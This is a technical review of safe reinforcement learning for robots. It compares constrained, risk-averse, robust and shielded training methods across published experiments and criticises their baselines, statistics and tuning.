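In 2022, Zuxin Liu and colleagues showed that policies trained to stay within a cost limit often exceed it when an attacker slightly alters their observations. One effective attack steers the policy towards higher reward and is hard to notice because the reward stays high while the cost rises.

Constrained training makes such failures likely when safer behavior earns less reward. For example, if a parcel robot is allowed an average of two close passes per shift and can deliver more parcels by using the whole allowance, the best policy averages exactly two. Any disturbance that adds close passes then takes it over the limit.

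Chen and colleagues tested the opposite case, robust training without a safety limit, on a walking humanoid and on a robot arm that opens a drawer. All five algorithms were either PPO, a widely used online algorithm, or modifications of it. Two of them, RAMU and SPiDR, combine robustness with a cost limit. For the drawer task, the team used 14 conditions outside the training ranges. An episode counted as a success if the drawer opened more than 30 cm, and as safe if the cost of pushing the arm's joints towards their limits stayed below 20.

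SPiDR and domain randomisation both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes, but SPiDR stayed within the budget in 84% of them and domain randomisation in none. On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest performance scores stayed upright in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that only the robust safe methods, SPiDR in particular, scored well on both performance and safety in both tasks.

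These results favour hybrids, but they can't show how much the robust component contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not test PPO with an ordinary multiplier and no robustness. Such a policy might have exceeded the budget under shift, as Liu and colleagues' results suggest, or it might have done as well as SPiDR. Domain randomisation had no cost limit in training, so its result of 0% shows mainly that a policy may exceed a budget it wasn't trained to meet. SPiDR still exceeded the budget in about one episode in six.

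### What robustness costs when nothing changes

The price of robustness is the return that a robust policy gives up when conditions match training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, measured it in a small game. Four agents each choose a safe or a risky action. If a fraction ρ of them choose the risky one, the group falls into a trap with probability

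(0.6 + σ)ρ

where σ is the size of the shift. If the group avoids the trap, its expected reward grows with the number of agents that took the risk. With σ = 0, a group in which everyone takes the risk is trapped 60% of the time. With σ = 0.4, it is always trapped.

Ghosh and colleagues trained agents to guard against shifts of various sizes and compared them with ordinary agents that used the same networks but assumed no shift. Without a shift, the ordinary agents averaged a return of 0.366, and the robust ones between 0.334 and 0.349. With a shift of σ = 0.4, the ordinary agents' average fell to 0.037. Robust agents trained for larger shifts averaged about 0.26, and those trained for a shift of only 0.1 got most of that benefit, averaging 0.214.

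Whether robust training is worthwhile depends on how likely the shift is. Agents trained for a shift of 0.3 lose 0.030 when nothing changes and gain 0.225 when σ is 0.4. If these are the only two cases, robust training gives a net gain on average when the probability of the 0.4 shift exceeds 0.030/(0.030 + 0.225), or about 12%.

The size of the robust agents' loss is very uncertain, however. Ghosh and colleagues used three training runs per setting, and the ordinary agents' return of 0.366 has a reported spread of ±0.444, about 15 times the loss of 0.030. In a separate test with more evaluation episodes, the loss was 0.054. In both tests, the benefit under the strong shift is much larger than the loss. The game also favours robust agents, because no shift makes the safe action lead to the trap. In a task without such an action, robustness could bring a larger loss and a smaller benefit.

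### Better trade-offs from a different update rule

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) improves constrained algorithms without changing their objective. It changes only how they update their policies. An ordinary update calculates which small change to the policy would most improve the objective, such as reward minus λ times cost, and makes that change. SHAPO first moves the policy a short distance in the direction that makes the objective worse, calculates the best change from there, and applies that change to the original policy.

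The detour alters how much the agent learns from rare actions. Suppose a policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For an action at distance a from the mean, the ordinary update is proportional to a. Under SHAPO, with a detour of length ρ, it is proportional to

(a − ρ) exp(ρa − ρ²/2) if the action turned out worse than average, and

(a + ρ) exp(−ρa − ρ²/2) if it turned out better.

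With ρ = 0.1, an action one standard deviation from the mean counts about 1% less than usual, whether its result is good or bad. For an action three standard deviations away, a bad result counts 30% more than usual and a good result 24% less. The agent therefore adjusts more after a rare accident than after a rare success.

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several constrained algorithms and trained each one five times on two Safety Gym tasks and two simulated running tasks, in which every fall counts as a failure. SHAPO improved safety, return or both in every comparison. It also made the worst episodes safer. Training on one task took 100 minutes with SHAPO and 85 without it.

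For one algorithm, Mani and colleagues compared training with and without SHAPO from several starting values of the Lagrange multiplier, rather than comparing single results. The starting value affects how much cost the agent incurs before the automatic updates take effect, so different values lead to different combinations of return and cost. The trade-off was better with SHAPO every time. Testing several starting values comes closer to comparing frontiers than most benchmarks do, and the results support their claim that SHAPO pushes the frontier outward.

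It is debatable whether SHAPO counts as a hybrid. It approximately maximises the worst result among policies close to the current one. This resembles the robust criterion, except that the worst case is taken over errors in the policy rather than over an uncertainty set of environment models. If SHAPO is just a better optimiser, then a constrained method can improve its trade-off without adding a second aim. A study that compares a new hybrid with a constrained method using an older update rule could then credit the combination of aims with a gain that a better optimiser would also have provided.

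### Weaknesses of the comparisons

Many of these results rest on few training runs. With five runs per method, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about twice the standard deviation between runs. With three runs, it has to be about three times the standard deviation. Choosing the best result from a long list also introduces bias. If eight equally good algorithms each had five runs, the best would still appear about 0.6 standard deviations above the average by chance.

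Methods also receive unequal training and tuning. In the main comparison by Chen and colleagues, ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, PPO, which they modify, for two million, and algorithms based on SAC for one million. Chen and colleagues kept the settings ATLA's developers had published, and they note that PPO's two million steps took half as long to run as SAC's one million. But ATLA and ATLA-SA are two of the three methods behind the gain of 5.5 points for online methods that change the learning rule, so part of that gain may come from longer training. Mani and colleagues searched for good values of SHAPO's two additional settings but left the baseline algorithms at their library settings. Giving the baselines the same number of extra attempts would have made the tuning more equal.

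Most of the safety comparisons use a single cost budget per task, such as 25 in *SafeOR-Gym* or 20 in the drawer task, so they can't show whether the methods would rank differently at other budgets.

Chen and colleagues' overall score averages over disturbances, so a policy can rank highly even if it fails completely under one of them. Robust methods are meant to prevent such failures.

All the comparisons in this section took place in simulation, where researchers decide what can go wrong and usually change one thing at a time. A real robot may face a heavier load, a slippery floor and a slow network at once. When Chen and colleagues combined such disturbances, the best robust methods lost more than half of their scores, so tests of single disturbances probably overstate how robust policies would be in use.

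## Experiments that combine risk, constraint and robustness objectives

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, SPiDR beat methods without a cost limit, but the comparison did not include a method that had a cost limit but lacked robustness. To measure what each of two ingredients adds to a hybrid, experimenters need at least four versions: one with neither, one with each alone, and one with both. If they train only the first and the last, either ingredient could be responsible for the whole gain. Experiments on an early hybrid from 2019 came close to this design.

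### Risk with robustness

Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to drive round a racetrack using camera images. The driver earns a small reward for progress and receives −2.5 when the car gets stuck or damaged. A second agent, the adversary, earns the opposite of the driver's reward and sometimes takes over the controls. Each agent has a network with ten output branches, or heads, which learn from different random samples of its experience. The heads therefore give ten estimates of an action's value, and the two agents score actions by

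driver: estimated value − 0.1 × variance of the ten estimates

adversary: estimated value + 0.1 × variance of the ten estimates

Training has three steps:

1. The driver learns alone for 550,000 steps. When Pan and colleagues added the adversary at the start, the driver failed to earn any reward.
2. The adversary then takes one step after every ten of the driver's.
3. Both agents keep learning from their own experience, using one randomly chosen head per episode as the estimated value.

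In tests, the driver simply uses the average of its ten heads, so the variance term affects only how it trains.

The variance measures how far the estimates disagree, not how much the results vary. If all ten heads have learned that an action causes a crash 5% of the time, their value estimates are similar and the penalty is close to zero. Unlike CVaR, the term therefore discourages unfamiliar actions more than it discourages actions with known risks.

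The table shows the average penalty per episode for stuck or damaged cars. A score of −0.1 corresponds to one penalty in 25 episodes.

| Training | No disturbance | Random disturbance | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Random disturbances and risk term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Adversary and risk term | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

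The hybrid had the lowest penalties in all three tests, including the one without disturbances. Pan and colleagues show the car's progress only as curves, so readers cannot tell from the penalties whether the safer car also drove more slowly. All four versions used the same kind of ten-head network and the same schedule of disturbances, but the two with an adversary also required training a second agent.

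The comparison has some weaknesses. The scores are averages of each version's best results, which favours methods that perform well only at some points in training. The risk term changes both agents, so the last row could be better because the driver was more careful or because it had trained against a more dangerous opponent. The test adversary intervened as often as the training adversary and on the same track, so the results don't show how the hybrid performs outside its training conditions.

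### Risk with constraints

An agent that maximises the CVaR of its total return has to keep track of the reward it has received so far. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, avoid this by applying the risk measure to the rewards of single steps. An optimized certainty equivalent is any risk measure of the form

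ρ(R) = max_t { t + E[g(R − t)] }

where t is a target and the function g determines how much shortfalls count. With g(u) = −(1/α) max(−u, 0), it equals CVaR. Lee and colleagues pool the steps of all episodes, giving later steps less weight through discounting, and apply the formula to the pool. For a fixed target, the designer only has to replace each reward r with

r′ = t − (1/α) max(t − r, 0)

and train as usual.

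This measure protects against bad moments but does not account for their concentration in a few shifts. Of the two warehouse robots in the first section, one had one close pass per shift and the other had ten in every tenth shift. Their pools contain the same share of close passes, so both robots get the same score, ignoring discounting. CVaR over whole shifts would give them different scores.

Constraints can take the same form, each with its own target. Once the targets are fixed, the problem is an ordinary constrained MDP with altered rewards, so it has no duality gap if some policy stays strictly within the limits. Lee and colleagues proved that the multiplier method remains exact when the targets are optimised too, if such a policy exists for every target in a region around the best ones. Designers don't know this region in advance, and if they start outside it, the solution may be only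 approximate. Whether the result holds without this condition is an open question.

The algorithm uses a standard learner, here PPO, as a subroutine:

1. Choose starting values for the targets and multipliers.
2. Combine the altered rewards into a single reward, weighting each constraint by its multiplier.
3. Run PPO to find a good policy for this reward.
4. Run the policy, update the multipliers in the usual way, and adjust the targets to increase the score.
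5. Return to step 2.

Lee and colleagues tested it on a simple robot in Safety Gymnasium, with random noise added to its actions. They maximized mean reward and used CVaR only in the constraint.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, hybrid | Reward, PPO | Reward, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
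| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The hybrid earned 89% less reward than PPO in Button and over a third less in Circle and Goal, but more than PPO in Push. PPO had no constraint in this comparison, so the results don't separate the effect of CVaR from the effect of having any constraint. Lee and colleagues note that no other PPO-based constrained method reached zero cost in the published Safety Gymnasium results, but those results come from a separate study. Each figure is an average over ten episodes, and ten episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95% confidence, with violations in up to 26% of episodes.

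In these four tasks, the CVaR constraint is equivalent to a stricter ordinary constraint. Each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, so the CVaR is the share of costly steps divided by α, up to a maximum of one. With α = 10%, limiting the CVaR to 0.2 is the same as limiting costly steps to 2% of the total. An ordinary constrained method could do this by changing its budget.

Lee and colleagues also ran tasks with a speed limit, which suit CVaR better because speed varies continuously. The target settled at the intended upper quantile of the robot's speeds, and the robots moved more cautiously than with unconstrained PPO. The noise was the same in training and testing, so these experiments did not test robustness to distribution shift.

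Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, use the exponential utility to describe survival. Let d(s) be the probability that the agent's next state is safe when it acts in state s. The probability of surviving n steps is then

E[exp(log d(s₀) + log d(s₁) + … + log d(sₙ₋₁))]

where the average is over paths in which every step is drawn from the safe next states only. In the long run this probability shrinks roughly in proportion to Λⁿ, for some Λ of at most one. With Λ = 0.999, for example, it falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

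Two controllers learn together. The emergency controller chooses actions to maximise Λ, assuming the worst possible behaviour from the regular controller. The regular controller minimises the average cost of the task, using transition probabilities shifted towards states from which long survival is likely. It learns more slowly than the emergency controller, so it can treat that controller as nearly fixed. Lin and colleagues proved that the emergency controller's estimates converge, under assumptions that include every safe state being reachable from every other.

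The experiments used a five-by-five grid with three unsafe cells and a simplified car task with 170 states. Each method had 100 training runs and the same number of steps. The method's final policies never entered an unsafe state and reached the goal more often than those of two earlier constrained methods, which both often failed.

However, the emergency controller had only two modes, and one of them, Shield, blocks every unsafe move, so an agent that always uses it is safe by construction. Lin and colleagues point out that with Shield on, the regular controller's learning rule reduces to an ordinary Q-learning rule for average cost. The most informative baseline would therefore have been ordinary Q-learning with Shield always on, but they did not include it. All the methods could use Shield, so the results do show that the new method learned to use it and the older ones often did not. Shield's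 drawback is that it lowers the success rate of intended moves from 70% to 60%. The test environments were the same as the training environments.

Meng Feng's MIT doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2025), argues that constrained methods often exceed their limits because every update aims for the highest possible performance, which pushes the policy close to the limit, where small errors in the estimated cost matter most. Feng's algorithm focuses on satisfying the constraint when an update has a high risk of violating it. It reduced violations by up to 99% compared with leading baselines, at similar task performance. Risk here means the chance of breaking a limit because of estimation errors, so the hybrid is closer to a constrained method with an adaptive safety margin than to one that uses CVaR.

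A soft constraint can also keep the policy close to existing data. Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani (2026), in *RAMAC*, train policies from a fixed dataset, without letting the agent experiment, by minimising

imitation loss − η × CVaR

where the imitation loss is large when the policy rarely takes the actions in the data. They added rare, heavy penalties to simulated running tasks and compared their main version with six other methods on six datasets. It had the highest mean return and the highest CVaR over the worst 10% of episodes on all six, so caution did not cost it any average return.

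Part of this lead may come from choosing when to stop training. In a second test with a fixed stopping point, a risk-neutral method had a CVaR of 448 on one of the walking tasks and the hybrid had 323, although the hybrid's result varied widely between training runs.

### Robustness with constraints

Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) were among those who applied this combination to simulated robots, in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. They pointed out that wear or a badly calibrated sensor can both reduce a policy's return and make it break its constraints. Their algorithm, which they tested only in simulation, aims to limit both effects.

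*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduces RAMU, a method that replaces the search for a worst environment with a risk measure. Suppose a designer considers five equally likely floors, on which an action's expected future costs are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. An ordinary learner would use the mean, 0.5. With CVaR over the worst 40% of floors, the learner uses the mean of the two highest costs, 0.8. For reward, it uses the mean of the two lowest values, which may not come from the same floors as the highest costs.

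RAMU uses separate worst cases for reward and cost, which avoids the mismatch that arises when an algorithm uses a single worst environment for both. Queeney and Benosman proved that the problem RAMU solves is equivalent to a robust constrained problem with suitable uncertainty sets, using the same duality that turns CVaR into a worst case over altered probabilities. The caution compounds over an episode, as it does when CVaR is applied at every step.

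*SPiDR* (2025) modifies the cost instead. The designer runs several simulators with different physical parameters and measures how much their predictions disagree. The agent then trains on

cost + κ × disagreement

where κ is a weight, using an ordinary constrained algorithm. Suppose the simulators' predictions of the parcel robot's next position differ by 1 cm on a straight aisle and by 20 cm in a fast turn. With κ = 2 per metre, the extra cost is 0.02 on the straight and 0.4 in the turn, so the robot learns to slow down before turning.

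The extra cost uses up part of the budget, so the robot behaves as though its budget were smaller. A plain constrained method with a smaller budget would also be more cautious, but it would be so everywhere, not just where the simulators disagree. Comparing the two at the same real cost would show whether the targeted caution earns more reward. The penalty also doesn't account for errors that all the simulators share.

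*SPiDR* reports good performance within the safety limits on three simulated benchmarks and on two real robot tasks, for which the policies were trained only in simulation. The robot tests are stronger evidence than most simulated ones because the researchers didn't choose how reality would differ from their simulators. The method's safety proof depends on the penalty covering the actual gap between simulator and reality, and in tests by Chen and colleagues the policy sometimes exceeded its budget.

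All of these methods limit a total or average cost, so they can tolerate one very large violation if the rest of the episode is safe. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the highest cost in an episode, again in the worst environment. Since multiplier methods may have a duality gap here even without robustness, they train the policy to minimise the larger of two numbers:

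max{ worst-case negative reward / β, worst-case peak cost − b }

where b is the limit and β is a large constant. If the negative reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the solution exceeds the limit by at most 1/((1 − γ)β). With γ = 0.99 and β = 1,000, that is 0.1.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the policy under varying gravity and collect episodes.
2. Compare the average negative reward, divided by β, with the largest estimated peak cost minus b.
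3. Update the policy with PPO to reduce whichever number is larger.
4. When updating the value estimates, add a penalty proportional to the size of the estimating network's weights. This penalty approximates the worst environment, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for it.

The formula still averages over chance events. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, falling early has a cost of 10 and the limit is 2. A policy that falls early in 15% of episodes and has zero cost in the rest has an expected peak cost of 1.5, so it meets the limit. The algorithm's check in step 2 is stricter because it uses the highest estimate over all the states in the batch.

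The cart also had to stay within one unit of the centre. Gravity varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in testing, so the test covered conditions outside the training range. The hybrid had a peak cost of zero. The same method trained without robustness also stayed below the limit, while a plain multiplier method exceeded it.

The results on the second task, a running robot, are less convincing. Gravity varied less in testing than in training. The hybrid stayed within the limit and earned the most reward under changed gravity, although two baselines had earned more during training in the unchanged environment. But the constraint limits only the torque that the policy requests, so capping every request at 0.5 would guarantee zero constraint cost under any gravity, without robust training.

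### The practical cost of training

All of the hybrids need extra settings, and most also need extra estimates. The table includes the studies that describe both in detail. A critic is a network that estimates future reward or cost.

| Study | Extra components | Extra settings | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A second agent and ten heads per network | Variance weight, number of heads, adversary's starting point and frequency | More than 550,000 steps |
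| Lee and colleagues | A target for each risk measure, a multiplier for each constraint | CVaR level, starting targets, two step sizes | 5 to 18 million steps |
| Lin and colleagues | Tables for emergency actions and long-run survival | Margin for switching actions, two learning schedules | 150,000 or 300,000 steps |
| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | A critic for peak cost | β, two robustness weights, length of the initial phase | Shown only as curves |
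| Fukazawa and colleagues | Critics for the whole distribution of returns, a policy that refines each action in five steps | CVaR level, risk weight η, number of samples from the worst outcomes | 2 million updates |

These lengths aren't comparable across studies, because the tasks differ and a step can take much longer with one method than with another. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give training times, though Pan and colleagues say they stopped at ten heads partly to keep training time manageable. Fukazawa and colleagues, by contrast, compare running times with those of recent baselines.

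Lee and colleagues state that their method needs more computation than risk-neutral ones because every update of the targets and multipliers requires a nearly optimal policy. Their bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. The bound is a guarantee rather than a description of typical behaviour, but they also report that training is long and that the step sizes need tuning.

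Tuning can take a lot of compute even when a method adds no networks, because a designer may have to repeat training for each candidate value. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set β to 25 for the cart and to 30,000 for the running robot. Fukazawa and colleagues tried six values of the risk weight between 1 and 1,000 for a variant of their method.

### Which ingredient does the work

In the driving experiment, how well the risk term and adversarial training worked together depended on the test. Against the adversary, the hardest test, the risk term alone improved the score by 0.1, adversarial training alone by 1.1, and both together by 2.0, so the two reinforced each other. Under random disturbances, an easier test, the gains were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, so the benefits partly overlapped. Without disturbances, adversarial training alone tripled the penalties, and adding the risk term removed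 that increase.

Fukazawa and colleagues found a clearer difference between the effects of the imitation loss and CVaR when they trained with each alone. Imitation kept the policy from choosing actions unlike those in the data, and CVaR improved the worst outcomes. According to their analysis, CVaR needs the imitation loss because small departures from the data can harm CVaR more than the mean. If two policies' action probabilities differ by a total variation distance of D, the CVaR of a bounded score can differ by up to D/α times the range of the score. With α at 10%, a difference of 1% can change the CVaR by up to a tenth of the range, ten times as much as it can change the mean.

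In the cart experiment, the new way of handling the constraint alone kept the agent within the limit under stronger changes in gravity, and adding robust training reduced the peak cost to zero. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added varying gravity and the penalty on the critic's weights together, so either could have caused the further reduction. They also trained the plain multiplier method only under normal gravity. Training it under varying gravity would show whether it failed because of its multiplier or because it had not been trained with the disturbance.

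## Experiments that pair a learned policy with a filter or backup controller

The hybrids in the last section built caution into the training problem, whereas an architectural hybrid leaves it to a separate component that can overrule the policy. This makes a good result harder to interpret, because it may come from the policy, the separate component, or both.

### Replacing, projecting and masking

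*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with a benchmark, describes three ways to restrict an agent to safe actions. Suppose the parcel robot enters an aisle where only speeds up to 1 m/s are safe, and its policy proposes 2 m/s. Action replacement substitutes some safe action, such as braking to a stop. Action projection picks the closest safe action, 1 m/s. Action masking removes every speed above 1 m/s before the policy chooses.

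Masking is simplest when the list of actions is finite, and it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) point out in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that correcting an action afterwards works with any algorithm but can bias what the agent learns. The designer must also decide which safe action to substitute. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed command, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent values most. The last option disturbs the agent's learned behaviour least.

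Projection needs a unique closest safe action. A robot heading straight for a pillar could turn slightly left or right, and both turns may be equally close to the action it proposed. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) avoid such ties by assuming that the safe set is convex, meaning that any blend of two safe actions is also safe. Designers often use a convex set that lies inside the true one, which excludes some safe actions but simplifies the calculations.

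### Which action the learner is told it took

The designer must also decide when the filter acts. If it acts only during deployment, the policy has not adapted to having its actions overridden, which somewhat reduced return in Zhang and colleagues' motion task, described earlier. If it acts only during training, the policy has to be safe on its own afterwards. If it acts during both, the policy can adapt to the filter but may also come to depend on it.

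When a filter changes the policy's action during training, the learner can credit the reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. For example, the policy might propose 2 m/s and the filter might slow the robot to 1 m/s.

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways to place the filter. In environment-side filtering, which Oh and colleagues used, the learner records its proposal, 2 m/s, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. In policy-side filtering, the filter becomes the last layer of the policy, so the learner records the filtered speed, 1 m/s, and calculates how a small change in the proposal would have changed it. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same for both, so the choice affects how well the agent learns but not what it could achieve in principle.

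Both arrangements have a problem called action aliasing. Proposals of 1.4 and 2 m/s both become 1 m/s and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish the proposal that was nearly right from the one that was far off. Suppose the best speed is 0.8 m/s. With policy-side filtering, the executed speed is min(a, 1), which doesn't change when a moves slightly up or down from 2. The gradient is therefore zero, and the policy can stay at 2 indefinitely. If the robot also chooses a sideways speed, projection turns (2, 0.3) into (1, 0.3). The learner can still improve the sideways speed, but it gets no information about the forward speed.

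With environment-side filtering, the learner relies on a critic that estimates the value of each proposal. The true value is the same for every proposed speed above 1 m/s, but the estimate from a network fitted to varied proposals may rise slightly towards the better speeds below the limit, and the policy can follow that slope. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm with policy-side filtering, as expected from the theory.

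The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. If the filter reduces speeds to 1 m/s and the penalty is 0.5 points per m/s, a proposal of 2 m/s loses 0.5 points and one of 1.4 m/s loses 0.2, which encourages the learner to slow down. A fixed penalty for every correction would be the same for both proposals. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with fixed penalties or none, and they report that Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on real quadrotors in 2025. Markgraf and colleagues also designed a similar penalty for policy-side filtering. With suitable remedies, policy-side filtering matched or beat environment-side filtering in a range of environments, but it needs more computation because the learner has to differentiate through the filter.

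If the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, the penalty doesn't change which policy is best. An unsafe proposal earns the same reward as its correction, minus the penalty, so proposing the correction directly is always better. But many policies add random noise to their actions to explore. A policy that aims exactly at the limit of 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 exceeds it by 0.08 m/s on average. It can reduce its penalty by aiming lower, so a large penalty will make it somewhat too slow.

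### What remains when the filter is switched off

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a policy trained with a safety filter can learn to act safely without it. The filter used control barrier functions, which limit how fast an agent may approach the edge of its safe set. In the main simulation, a point had to reach a goal in a two-dimensional world without hitting obstacles or walls.

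During training, the filter corrects each proposed velocity, and the agent also loses reward according to

min(margin, 0) + exp(−(size of correction)²/σ²) − 1

where the margin is negative when the proposal breaks the barrier condition. Suppose an obstacle is 0.5 units away, the filter allows an approach speed of 0.5, and the policy proposes 1. The first term is −0.5 and, with their σ of 0.5, the exponential part adds −0.63. They multiply the sum by 100, so this one step costs about 113 points. Reaching the goal earns one point, and progress towards it earns at most 20 per step. The agent therefore has a very strong incentive to stop needing corrections.

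They trained four versions and tested them in 1,000 random environments. A run succeeded if the agent reached the goal.

| Training | Success with filter in use | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it. When the filter was removed, this policy succeeded less often than the ordinary policy, which had been trained without one. A likely reason is that the filtered agent received no penalty for proposing dangerous actions. The ordinary agent lost a point for every collision, while the filtered agent could head straight for the goal and let the filter steer it around obstacles.

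Most of the safety that remains when the filter is removed seems to come from the penalty. Training with both the filter and the penalty raised success from 91.9% to 92.7% compared with the penalty alone, a difference small enough to arise by chance in 1,000 test environments. The gap was larger when random noise disturbed the agent's motion (91.7% with both, 87.6% with the penalty alone), so training with the filter may help more in less predictable conditions. These tests don't measure how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained.

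Removing the filter still raised the failure rate of the version with both ingredients from 1% to 7.3%. The study also did not test an ordinary policy with a filter added after training, so it can't show whether a designer who plans to keep the filter needs to train with it.

Yang and colleagues left out the run-time filter because noisy estimates of position and speed make it unreliable on a humanoid robot, where computing power is also limited. They trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and transferred them to the robot without further learning. The robot slowed or turned away from obstacles even when its velocity command directed it towards them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 cm high without a camera view of the terrain. With a policy trained without the barrier terms, the humanoid caught its feet on such steps and stumbled. They do not report the number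 of attempts or the failure rate for the robot, so these tests show that the behaviour can transfer, but not how reliably.

### A shield that did all the work

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall (2026) keeps the backup controller in place permanently. The shield learns the robot's dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The designer supplies a simple linear backup controller and a set of states that the robot is certified never to leave under that controller.

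Like the rollout filter of Oh and colleagues, the shield predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over after the proposed action. This shield predicts a fixed number of steps, called the recovery horizon. But it also computes a region around each predicted state, meant to contain the true state with high probability, such as 99.99%. The shield allows the learned action only if all the regions stay within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the certified set.

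The policy itself trains inside the learned model, without the shield. A simulated run that becomes unsafe simply ends, with no further reward.

Goodall compared the shield with two constrained methods, CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, using five training runs each. The table shows five of the ten tasks. By the end of training, the shielded agent's measured probability of staying safe was 100% in all of them, although it had some violations early on, while its model was still inaccurate.

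| Task | Return, shield | Return, CPO | Safe, CPO | Return, PPO-Lagrangian | Safe, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, with target speed | 30.7 | 152.0 | 98.0% | 171.0 | 81.1% |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | −30.4 | 99.5% | 73.2 | 88.4% |
| Second obstacle course | 22.9 | 15.3 | 93.9% | 34.2 | 0% |
| Road with speed limit | 23.0 | 22.9 | 97.4% | 22.9 | 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,005 | 97.6% | 624 | 0% |

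On the road and mountain car tasks, the shielded agent was the safest and got the highest reward. On the cart task, its reward was 80% lower than CPO's. Avoiding every failure may explain some of that loss, but probably not all of it, because an earlier shield that used the exact dynamics and ran without noise got a reward of 65.1 on the same task with no failures. The comparison also favours the shield, which had a backup controller and a certified safe set that the constrained methods lacked.

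Goodall reports that the shield intervened at every step on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so the learned policy contributed nothing. The agent never failed, and its return of 1,000 was close to CPO's 1,005. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot earns one point for each step it stays upright, plus more for moving forward. The backup controller alone would therefore earn the same 1,000 by balancing on the spot. CPO's return suggests that it hardly moved forward either.

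The shield rejected all of the policy's actions because a linear controller is guaranteed to stabilise a hopping robot only when it is very near its resting posture. Goodall concludes that the method depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the certified set. On the other tasks the policy did contribute, but it was still unsafe without the shield at the end of training.

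### Two risk thresholds on a slippery cliff

Pranger and Könighofer built TempestPy, a software toolkit that computes shields and connects them to standard training programs. In one test, an agent crosses a grid of slippery tiles beside a pool of lava. It earns one point for reaching the goal and loses one for slipping into the lava. The shield masks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. An action's risk is the probability that the agent ever ends up in the lava if it takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

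They trained agents with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and without a shield, for five runs each. Both shields kept the agents away from the lava, at a distance that depended on the threshold. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and slipped into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping in throughout training. In a second test, an agent had to get past a patrolling opponent. The shield assumed the worst about the opponent's moves and allowed no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned the task, while the unshielded one failed to learn to avoid being caught. In both tests, the shield made learning easier as well as safer, as the filter did for the car in the experiments by Oh and colleagues.

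A threshold on the risk of each action can allow a much higher risk over a whole episode. If an agent takes 20 actions, each with a 1% chance of slipping into the lava and no lasting danger otherwise, it fails in 18% of episodes. With a threshold of 0.1%, it fails in 2%. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem by tracking a failure budget for the whole run.

### Training the policy to need fewer corrections

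*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) addresses cases in which nobody can write down the safe set. For example, a four-legged robot may scuff a foot and fall several steps later. The method uses simulated falls to train a group of networks to predict whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. It combines their predictions with CVaR, which gives the most weight to the pessimistic ones. The filter adjusts an action slightly when the predicted safety would otherwise drop too fast. An extra term in the training objective pulls the policy's proposals towards the corrected actions.

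The filter changes the action less when the networks' predictions differ more. If safety would fall short by 0.4, the filter might change the action by 0.4 when the predictions match exactly, but by only 0.2 when they differ widely. This avoids large corrections based on poor predictions, but it also makes the filter weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the policy is likely to need it most. The method has no formal guarantee.

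In simulation, the filtered policy fell less often than either ordinary PPO or PPO with a filter that looked only one step ahead. The difference from ordinary PPO was largest when noise disturbed the actions. The main comparison doesn't include the new filter without the extra training term, so the term's contribution is unclear.

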